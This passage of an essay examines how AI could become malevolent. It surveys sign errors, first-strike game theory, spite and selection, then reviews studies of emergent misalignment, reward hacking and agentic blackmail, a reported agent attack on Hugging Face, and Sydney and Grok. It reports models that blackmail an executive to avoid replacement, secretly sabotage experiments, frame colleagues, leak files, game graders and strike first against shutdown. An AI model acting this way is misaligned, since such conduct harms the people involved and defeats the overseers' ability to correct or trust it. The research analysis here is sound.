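For other values of the weight w, the fully reversed system scores hurting people at 200w − 40, which is better than doing nothing only when w is above 0.2. The correct system shared only when w was above 0.8, so any system that cared enough about people to share would become malicious if a bug reversed its whole objective. An indifferent system with the same bug would do nothing.

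Reversing an AI's objective would make it only as malicious as the original objective was benevolent. If a machine had learned to value smiley faces instead of happy people, reversing its objective would make it try to get rid of smiley faces rather than make people unhappy.

Somebody would also probably notice the error. The 2019 model could do nothing worse than write obscene stories, and anyone who read them would have known something was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a version of Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets a worker stop the production line, so that anyone rating the texts could stop the training. A sign error could produce a malevolent superintelligence only if nobody checked the system for a long time, or if it learned to hide its aims before anyone checked.

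A reversal after training would leave people less time to react. Yampolskiy imagines somebody changing one sign in the objective of a system built to cure cancer, which then tries to cause as many cases as possible. He also mentions a cosmic ray flipping a single bit on which a system's friendliness depends, though he considers this highly unlikely. Today's language models have no such bit, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, but a system that planned with a separate, explicit objective might have one.

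Smaller reversals, in which training data records the worse of two answers as the better one, are common. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) call them "ubiquitous" in *When Human Preferences Flip* and offer a training method that copes with them. Random errors weaken what a model learns but don't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the comparisons. The errors may not be random, though, and Xu and colleagues' method allows some comparisons to be more error-prone than others. If people got most comparisons of one unusual kind wrong, a model could learn the opposite of what they wanted in that area and behave well everywhere else. This would be harder to notice than a complete reversal, but it would be far from malice.

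### Striking first

People and AIs could also become enemies because they fear each other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law makes this likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law will support him. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee that have a reason to strike even earlier. Each side also has a reason to make its attack total, so that nobody is left to retaliate.

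Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with invented payoffs. For people, "attacking" includes switching off or retraining the AI.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. So the AI does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

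Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a peace treaty, because a breach would leave nobody able to sue. But they could trade, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and a side that attacked would lose all its future trade. With these payoffs, peace is worth more than a surprise attack once trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's total. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to.

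This account of how a war could start without hatred is convincing, but it depends on payoffs that nobody can measure yet. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, because it destroyed much of what the winner wanted, each side would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and they limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, roughly at human level. A superintelligence that could overpower humanity without risk would have little reason to fear a first strike and might not need to trade with humans.

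### Spite and threats

Neither side in that game gains anything from the other's suffering as such. A spiteful agent does, because it values

u(self) − s · u(other)

Here u(self) is the agent's own payoff, u(other) is the other side's, and s is a positive number that measures how much the agent minds the other side doing well.

Suppose someone has 10 units to divide and offers the agent a share. If the agent refuses, neither gets anything. An agent with s = 0 gains from any offer above zero. With s = 0.5, an offer of x is worth x − 0.5(10 − x), or 1.5x − 5, so the agent refuses anything below about 3.3. Accepting 3, for example, would leave the other side with 7 and be worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 to the agent, which is less than the zero it gets by refusing.

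Spite can benefit an agent, because somebody who knows about it will offer 3.4 to an agent that would otherwise have got almost nothing. Threats work in a similar way. If one AI cares about people, another could threaten to hurt them unless it gets what it wants, even if it is indifferent to them itself. The threat works only if the first AI believes it, and a threat is easy to believe when it comes from a system that would enjoy carrying it out.

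The danger is that the other side may guess wrong. If it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the agent is spiteful, it expects to get about 8 units by offering almost nothing, but only 6.6 by offering 3.4. So it makes the low offer, and one time in five they both end up with nothing.

Spite also increases the amount of trade needed to make peace better than attacking. In Salib and Goldstein's game, without spite, trade had to add more than 2,000 to each side's total. For a side with s = 0.5, peace with trade worth g to each side is worth 1,500 + 0.5g, and a successful surprise attack is still worth 5,000, so g has to be more than 7,000. With s = 1, no amount of equal trade is enough.

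An agent with s = 0.5 is mostly a stubborn bargainer among equals. In the toy example, the same attitude towards people means w = −0.5, which is below the threshold of −0.4, so a system with the power to do as it liked would choose to hurt them.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite more loosely, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. An agent might be spiteful towards everybody, one group, or only those who have wronged it. They think training could produce spite in several ways, for instance because spite can be useful in bargaining.

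Competition for first place could also make an AI hostile. If a contest rewards only the winner, an agent with 10 points can beat a rival with 12 by giving up 3 points to make the rival lose 6, since it then leads 7 to 6. If the reward were the number of points, the same move would only leave the agent 3 points worse off. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting AIs for their absolute scores instead of their rank.

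An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good, or by learning to punish too harshly. If agents in training expect such severe punishment for cheating that none of them cheats, nobody ever carries out the punishment, so training doesn't make it milder. Human revenge may have a similar history. It probably evolved because it deters attackers, but people in experiments also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. They have come to want revenge for its own sake rather than for safety, and instrumental hostility in an AI could turn into final malice in the same way.

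There are good reasons to doubt that this would produce much spite. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to do serious harm to others, whatever they have done, is rare in humans. Spite also helps in bargaining only if others can detect it, and in the game-theoretic models they cite, selection doesn't favour it when preferences are hidden. But spite could also arise in ways that don't depend on anyone detecting it. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers could prevent spite in an AI whose training had gone wrong, because nobody understands well enough how training shapes a system's final goals.

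### Competition among AIs

AIs could become ruthless without anyone training them to be, if ruthless AIs spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this to happen. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet all three, because companies will use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever do best.

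Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will feel pressure to copy it. Even a small advantage compounds. If 1% of AIs follow the looser rule and their numbers grow 5% faster per generation than the rest, they will make up half of all AIs after about 94 generations. That is nearly eight years if a generation lasts a month, and about three months if it lasts a day.

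The winners in this story are selfish, but Hendrycks writes that "selfish behavior does not require malevolent intentions". A male lion kills another male's cubs because their mother will then mate sooner, and he doesn't need to hate the cubs to do it. An AI could likewise deceive its overseers to gain influence without hating them.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are very easy to satisfy. Domestic animals meet them too, but breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they often choose docile ones. Developers likewise choose which AIs to keep, and they can select for obedience. They can also foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from competitors and replace a whole design at once, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs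 could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

The comparison with breeding works only if breeders can see what they are selecting. Three researchers who had warned about "evolvable AI" objected that people will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders, too, had only outward behaviour to judge by for thousands of years. But a sufficiently intelligent AI, unlike a dog, might work out that its future depends on seeming tame. Developers who selected for tame behaviour could then end up with AIs that were merely good at appearing tame.

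Boudry doubts that present AIs have any drives of their own, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating ones. He is also somewhat reassured that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. This is less reassuring for AI, because parasites need their hosts to survive, whereas an AI with its own factories and power stations might not need people.

Natural selection has produced real malice at least once, in humans, whose main rivals were other humans. The main rivals of a superintelligent AI would probably be other AIs, so if selection made it hateful, it might hate them rather than people.

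### How close each route comes to final malice

A complete sign error, which reverses a system's entire objective, comes closest to making harm an AI's final goal, because the system would never have a reason to stop hurting people. It is also among the easiest mistakes to notice, so it is not the most likely way for an AI to become malicious.

Human intent ranks next. It leads to final malice if someone manages to build hatred into a machine or copies a sadist's brain. But armies, criminals and most dictators would be content with a machine that obeyed them.

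Conflict ranks below intent because much of the hostility it produces is a means to safety or profit. An AI that struck first to protect itself would have little reason to continue once its enemy was helpless. Spite can outlast the conflict, but a vengeful AI might leave alone anyone who had never wronged it. Competition among AIs ranks last because an AI that used resources on cruelty that brought no advantage would have fewer left for spreading than a rival that didn't.

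These routes could also combine. An army might train AIs in simulated battles and reward them for the enemy's losses. Its officers would want only victory, but such a reward puts a negative weight on the enemy's welfare. If they kept copying the highest-scoring AIs, they could end up with systems that valued the enemy's losses for their own sake, even after the war.

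## Do present AI systems behave malevolently?

Language models have already written that AIs should enslave people. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained the model only to write insecure computer code. They discovered the behavior in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They started with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally gives polite and helpful answers, and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it a little further, on 6,000 programming requests. Each request came with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. When they then asked the model about unrelated topics, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes.

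*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. A second AI model scores each answer out of 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and his colleagues had fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how widespread the effect was, since handpicked questions can exaggerate it.

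Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a course on computer security. Flawed code alone therefore didn't make the model hostile. The hostility seems to depend on what the code implies about its author, who harms a user by hiding a flaw in their program but not by supplying one they requested for teaching. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase, and it gave hostile answers to other questions only when those questions contained the phrase.

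The model's statements come close to expressing final malice, a desire to hurt people as an end in itself. But the model gave up nothing by making them, and nobody tested whether it would give up anything to hurt people.

### Other models and other bad lessons

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon found that the effect wasn't specific to code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they wrote 6,000 questions and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers didn't. A model trained on bad advice about cars, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong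 ones.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition than Betley's. An answer had to show malicious intent to harm or control people, or promote something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power wasn't enough. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so fine-tuning can't cause it only by wearing that training away. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. Scores contain much less information than 6,000 written answers, so the researchers concluded that the model probably already contained something that so little information could activate.

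Later results vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model from Meta whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Nadaf, working with a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could not reproduce the contrast between ordinary and educational requests for insecure code. Models trained on the ordinary requests gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the expected pattern. A more sensitive test, which measured how the first step of training shifted the model's preferences between prepared answers, found a small difference in the expected direction. Nadaf tested only one model and used a different judge, so this doesn't overturn the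 result for GPT-4o, but it does make the explanation based on the author's intentions less certain.

A model's rate of misalignment also doesn't measure how malicious it is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the effect broad but uneven, because it is much stronger on some questions than on others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, since two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that their models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Telling someone that they can go scuba diving without training is dangerous, but it looks more like indifference than hatred.

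### Where the villain comes from

To predict human writing well, a language model has to predict what a nurse would write and what a swindler or a murderer in a novel would say. It therefore learns many characters, or *personas*, and later training makes it answer as one of them, the helpful assistant. If developers then train it to give bad medical advice, the training could strengthen a character who would give such advice, and that character would have other habits too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere.

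Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. The model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which they split into separate features using a tool called a *sparse autoencoder*. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject or tone. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened each one to see whether it changed the model's answers, and kept the ten with the most influence.

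The researchers named the most influential feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's examples are a Nazi war criminal and a villain from fan fiction. When the researchers strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of what they call a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models mostly removed the malice. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm and satire, so some of the apparent malice may have been closer to joking.

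The model's helpful character also weakens. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked for features whose activity had fallen. The feature with the largest drop was active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

AI systems probably learn some malevolent behavior from fiction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. By strengthening a single feature, they could make as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This links the features to such stories, but it doesn't prove that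 a model trained without the stories would lack the features.

Nadaf tested the idea in another way, by having a model read the same reply twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf then blocked this difference while training the model on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random part of the activity of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the difference to a model that had never had bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. But the block also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have worked by preventing that learning rather than by keeping the model from taking on a reckless character.

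In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to "evil". The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* explains that they compared a model's activity when it displayed a trait with its activity when it didn't. The difference is a *persona vector*. Developers can monitor this vector to see whether a model is becoming more evil, and subtract it to make the model less so. They can also add it during training, which works rather like a vaccine because the model no longer has to change itself in that direction to fit bad examples in the training data.

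*Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the same technique and describes its "evil" persona as making people suffer "out of malice and hatred" and enjoying their pain. That is final malice almost by definition. But the same list also includes "humorous", "passionate" and "loser". A model needs an internal description of a hateful person to write one, just as a novelist does. The "evil" direction shows that malice is available inside the model, and emergent misalignment shows that careless training can bring it out. Neither shows that the model is malicious when nobody has strengthened that character.

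### From cheating to sabotage

Betley's examples were artificial, since no company would train its product on 6,000 security flaws. But companies do sometimes reward models for cheating, because the programs that grade a model's work can give full marks to a trick that doesn't solve the problem. Using such tricks is called *reward hacking*. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks in which the tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to those tasks. In one test, it sabotaged research on detecting cheating 12% of the time.

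Much of this disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called *inoculation prompting*. This resembles the security course in Betley's experiment, because the model does the same thing but no longer has to be the kind of character who does it deceptively.

The UK's AI Security Institute tried to repeat the experiment with open models, since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the models learned to cheat quite reliably, but they showed wider misbehaviour only inconsistently. Each model's misalignment score is its average across six tests. One of the worst models averaged 12.8%, but it would have averaged 2.4% without one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. In one setting, the largest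 model became significantly less misaligned after learning to cheat.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of malice, but it deceived people more and undermined their oversight more often. A model that cheats has practical reasons to do both. Framing a colleague usually has a practical purpose too, which is to shift the blame. So the reward-hacking studies mostly show something like hostility as a means to an end, with a few nastier outbursts that nobody can yet produce consistently.

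### Blackmail in an imaginary office

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies by putting them in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace the model with a system that has opposite goals. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. One model from Meta did not blackmail him until the researchers adjusted the wording.

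The models were not looking for someone to hurt. The researchers had deliberately closed off other routes by making the rest of the board unreachable and implying that honest persuasion had already failed. They report that the models preferred ethical methods when these were available. When they ran the scenarios with neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over its goals, no model misbehaved. A model with final malice would have had less reason to behave well in that condition, since it still had the same job and the same power to send emails, and could have humiliated somebody for the pleasure of it.

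Blackmail here is hostility as a means to an end, like that of Good's machine towards its opponents. This makes it harder to explain why some models misbehaved when they faced replacement by a better system with the same priorities, which would have continued their work. They may have valued their own survival, or they may have been imitating the familiar story of an AI that resists being shut down.

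Anthropic now leans towards the second kind of explanation, in that it traces the blackmail mainly to what the model had learned from human writing. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, failed to discourage this behaviour in a model that could take actions. Showing a model examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about its intended character and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material resembled the test.

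Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. That is real progress, but Anthropic is evaluating its own models, and it is easy to train a model to pass a well-known test. After training on similar situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out a Claude model that would choose to take catastrophic action.

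Newer models also do damage for better reasons than self-preservation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes simulations in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in another eight. It objected that the experiment would take away a model's ability to withdraw its consent. In a different scenario, GPT-5.5 leaked a dishonest founder's files to warn his investors. In other runs it helped him hide a payment to himself, but the bad motive was the founder's. A system that deceives its operators out of concern for somebody else may be dangerous, but it is not malevolent in any of the three senses.

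Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case. After a volunteer who maintained widely used software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him. This looks like spite, but they interpret it as an attempt to change his mind, which would make it instrumental. One incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest real case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking ability joined the attack. METR investigated the agents' messages and reasoning and reported in August. It thought their main purpose was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

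The agents harmed Hugging Face because it was preventing them from getting information they were trying to get. Their motive had nothing to do with the company or the people who work there, so the hostility was instrumental and combined with indifference.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied how a model might acquire such a motive. They trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations based on the recent incidents, it then attacked outside companies, even after describing them as real. The model never did this before the training. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning was full of concern for the score. When a test had no clear grader, or offered no reward for bad behaviour, it seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself.

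This makes reward hacking a plausible but unproven cause of the July attack, since Hacker-Opus is a different company's model. It also shows that hatred has little to do with such behavior. Hacker-Opus gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and would presumably have given safe advice for the same reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a count in which models wrote out a rationale in 72% of cheating cases, often treating the trick as a legitimate solution.

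All of this evidence about motives relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which Lynch and colleagues caution may not be faithful. A model could write about its score but act for another reason. The experiments are therefore more convincing where changing the situation changed the behaviour, as it did when Hacker-Opus had no grader.

### Sydney and Grok

The public first encountered an apparently malevolent chatbot in February 2023, when Microsoft released a new version of its search engine Bing. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him. Microsoft said that long conversations confused the model and that it tended to reflect the tone of the questions. The company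 limited conversations to five exchanges, and such messages became much rarer.

Sydney could do almost nothing except write, and it carried out none of its threats. Nobody outside the companies could examine its training, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It showed, two years before Betley's experiment, that a company could accidentally release a model with a hostile character in it.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turned hateful without new training. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", which The Decoder mentions as an extreme example of a problematic persona. xAI had recently changed Grok's standing instructions. It later blamed a set of instructions, active for about 16 hours, that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were vile.

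Grok's messages expressed hatred of a group of people and could hurt readers whatever was going on inside the model, but they are weak evidence about its aims. The hatred appeared when Grok was given a few sentences of instructions and stopped when xAI deleted them, so it came from the instructions and the surrounding posts at least as much as from Grok.

### Are these only performances?

A sceptic can say that all of these systems are acting, and that they no more want to harm anyone than an actor playing Iago does. The evidence on emergent misalignment supports this quite well. The strongest feature produces a comic villain, and others produce satire. Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes named the role they were playing in their private reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

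An actor who plays a murderer has a life outside the play, and his own aims stop him from using a real knife. It isn't obvious that a language model has anything similar, since the helpful assistant is also a character that training has strengthened. And if a model can send emails or run programs, it can actually blackmail someone while playing a role, whatever we call the state behind it. The comparison with acting is therefore a good reason not to infer hatred from a model's words, but it offers little reassurance about safety.

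*Persona corruption and role miscasting* distinguishes two ways bad training might affect a model's characters. It might make every character behave worse, or it might make a "bad person" character appear in more situations. In the second case, the decent character is still there to return to. OpenAI's experiments on restoring the assistant fit this case better, though other models may differ.

### Low rates and forced choices

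Neither the 6% rate in Betley's main test nor the 96% rate for blackmail estimates how often an ordinary user will encounter a hostile AI. The first came from a model that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and the second came from a situation with no other way out. Lynch and colleagues say they searched for failures and kept adjusting the details of their scenarios until they found some.

But low rates are less reassuring when people use a system constantly. A model that gives a hostile answer 6% of the time has about a 46% chance of giving at least one in ten independent answers. Small samples can also hide a problem. Ten of the twelve models that Lynch and colleagues tested never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but with only 20 runs each, their true rates could still be as high as about 16%.

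Provocation is also a weaker excuse than it seems. People judge character partly by how someone acts under pressure, and a powerful AI would sooner or later face a situation in which causing harm was the easiest way to achieve its goal. Nobody had threatened to replace the agents that attacked Hugging Face. And if the models had blackmailed people only because they recognised a test, they should have done it less when they thought the situation was real. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. Newer evidence is unclear. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't.

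### Does a persona last?

An AI would have to keep a malevolent goal over time to carry out a plan to conquer the world. OpenAI needed only 120 examples of good code to remove the misalignment from the model trained on bad code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. A final goal in Bostrom's or Omohundro's sense should be harder to remove, because the system would have a reason to protect it.

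Suppose that a hostile persona appears in 20% of a model's answers, and that a harmful project takes ten steps. If the steps were independent, the persona would appear in all ten about once in ten million attempts. But the steps are not independent, because a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, and the model tends to continue in the same character. This is probably why Sydney's behavior got worse in long conversations.

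Agents can also pick up a character from written records. In the simulation of the AI laboratory, Gemini began with little information and read old messages in which it had apparently objected to the experiment. It then acted on that objection, although the researchers had invented the history. A hostile persona could last for weeks in the same way if the agent left notes for its next session, even if the persona had no permanent place in the model itself. People could get rid of it by deleting the notes, if they knew where to find them.

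### What would show a stable malicious aim?

The best evidence of malevolence would be a system that gave up some of its task score to hurt people. Suppose an agent can finish its task in two ways. One scores 100 and harms nobody, and the other scores 99 and does 10 units of harm. In the toy objective U = T + wH, T is the task score, H is the effect on human welfare (−10 for the harmful option), and w is the weight the agent gives that effect. An indifferent agent has a w of 0 and chooses the harmless option. An agent would prefer the harmful option only if 99 − 10w were more than 100, which means that w is below −0.1. Researchers could then lower the harmful option's score. An agent that still chose it at a score of 80 would have a w below −2.

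Researchers testing for malice would have to make sure that the agent understood the harm, believed it was real, and wasn't following an instruction or imitating an example. The victims should be strangers who couldn't threaten the agent or get in its way, and no grader should seem to want the harm. OpenAI points out that a model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, so good behaviour in front of a grader doesn't rule out malice either. None of the experiments described here has found a model that was malicious by this standard. Hacker-Opus, which did some of the worst things, stopped when it had nothing to gain.

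The preference should also survive changes in role, language and instructions, and return after a few hundred examples of good behaviour appear to have removed it. It would be especially worrying if the model misled its developers to avoid being retrained, and did so to keep hurting people rather than to finish a task.

A model clever enough to act malevolently might also recognise a test and behave harmlessly, in which case researchers would have to look inside it. Wang and colleagues saw the "toxic persona" feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's answers still showed no malice. This is useful as an early warning, but the feature also responds to villains in fan fiction, so researchers can't tell from its activity alone whether a model is planning to hurt someone or reading about it.

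## Would true malevolence be worse than indifference?

Although final malice looks unlikely, some researchers worry about it because they think a malevolent superintelligence could do something much worse than kill everyone.

An indifferent superintelligence would probably kill people fairly quickly. A malevolent one might keep them alive, because the dead can't suffer. If its objective ranks outcomes by how much people suffer, it also has a reason to prolong their lives and create more people. Ellison's AM keeps its five survivors alive and prolongs their lives, but doesn't create more people.

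Malevolence leads to a worse outcome than indifference only if the system cares a lot about making people suffer, as AM does. A machine that just wanted people dead would leave the world much as the paperclip maker would. In the toy example, a mildly malicious system took everything for its task, as an indifferent one did.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An *s-risk*, short for "suffering risk", is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) defines it slightly differently, in terms of "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with expected future suffering. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) repeats this definition, but his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst* compares the suffering with all that has existed on Earth so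 far, in a passage quoted in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025).

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the future will contain 100,000 times as much suffering as all of history, whatever anyone does. An event that adds 1,000 times the suffering of all history is an s-risk under the 2022 definition. It may not be one under the 2016 definition, because it adds only 1% to the suffering people should expect.

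A future can contain an s-risk and still be good on the whole. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings and 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, and call it an s-risk but not an existential risk. Max Daniel, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, which would leave this case out. Rozas, in *Review of the book* (2023), complains that if only total suffering counts, a few minutes of mild discomfort for everybody in a galaxy full of wonderful lives would be a serious s-risk. The passage that Knutsson quotes avoids this problem because it requires the suffering to be severe.

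An s-risk doesn't require malice either. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls an s-risk "agential" if somebody causes the suffering on purpose, "incidental" if it is a side effect of pursuing something else, and "natural" if no agent is involved. He compares incidental s-risks to factory farming, which killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020. An indifferent superintelligence might simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals suffer, or run its factories with minds that can feel pain. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could suffer. If one could, indifference might also lead to something worse than extinction, though the AI would make only as many suffering minds as it had a use for.

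### The near miss

Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an AI with almost the right values, which he calls a *near miss*, could be worse than one with completely alien values. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would not care about minds, but one with nearly human values would, and might fill the universe with them. A small mistake about what is good for those minds could then make vast numbers of them miserable.

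In Tomasik's toy case *SignFlip*, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a sign error makes it pursue the opposite. He considers another case, *MisconfiguredMinds*, slightly more realistic. In it, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is a little wrong, so it makes abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression or anxiety. This AI isn't malevolent in any of the three senses. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in *SignFlip* because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

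People make near misses too. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a security warning from Google was real. Charles Delavan, one of the IT staff, meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's email. A gibberish reply would have done no harm.

Most mistakes about happiness would probably lead an AI to make things that can't suffer. The smiley faces that Yudkowsky expected from Hibbard's machine would replace living people, but they would feel nothing. To create *MisconfiguredMinds*, an AI would have to understand that only conscious minds can be happy, know how to build them, and be wrong only about which ones are happy. It could presumably find out that the minds it built were miserable, but it would have no reason to care if its objective counted them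 as happy.

Tomasik compares the danger of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. A near miss is almost impossible if nobody tries to give AI human values, and impossible if somebody succeeds perfectly. The risk is highest at some point between, so research on alignment could increase it for a while. Language models have probably brought AI closer to human values than the designs people imagined in 2006, but nobody knows whether AI is now before or past the peak.

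He also makes a rough calculation for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. If the future will by default contain 1 unit of suffering out of a physically possible million, an AI that shares their aim can remove at most 1 unit. But if the sign of its goal flips and it maximizes suffering instead, it can add 999,999. If the chance of a flip is more than one in a million, they would do better on average not to give the AI their values. For people who want to maximize paperclips, the same calculation favors giving the AI their values, because the future will contain hardly any paperclips by default and an AI that wrongly tried to minimize them would destroy very little.

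Tomasik made up the one-millionth figure, and he calls the calculation simplistic. He also doubts that near misses are the most dangerous outcome overall, since an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid torture, while a paperclip maker would simulate creatures in agony if that helped it make paperclips. Still, his argument shows that moving an AI's values closer to ours isn't always safer.

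### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

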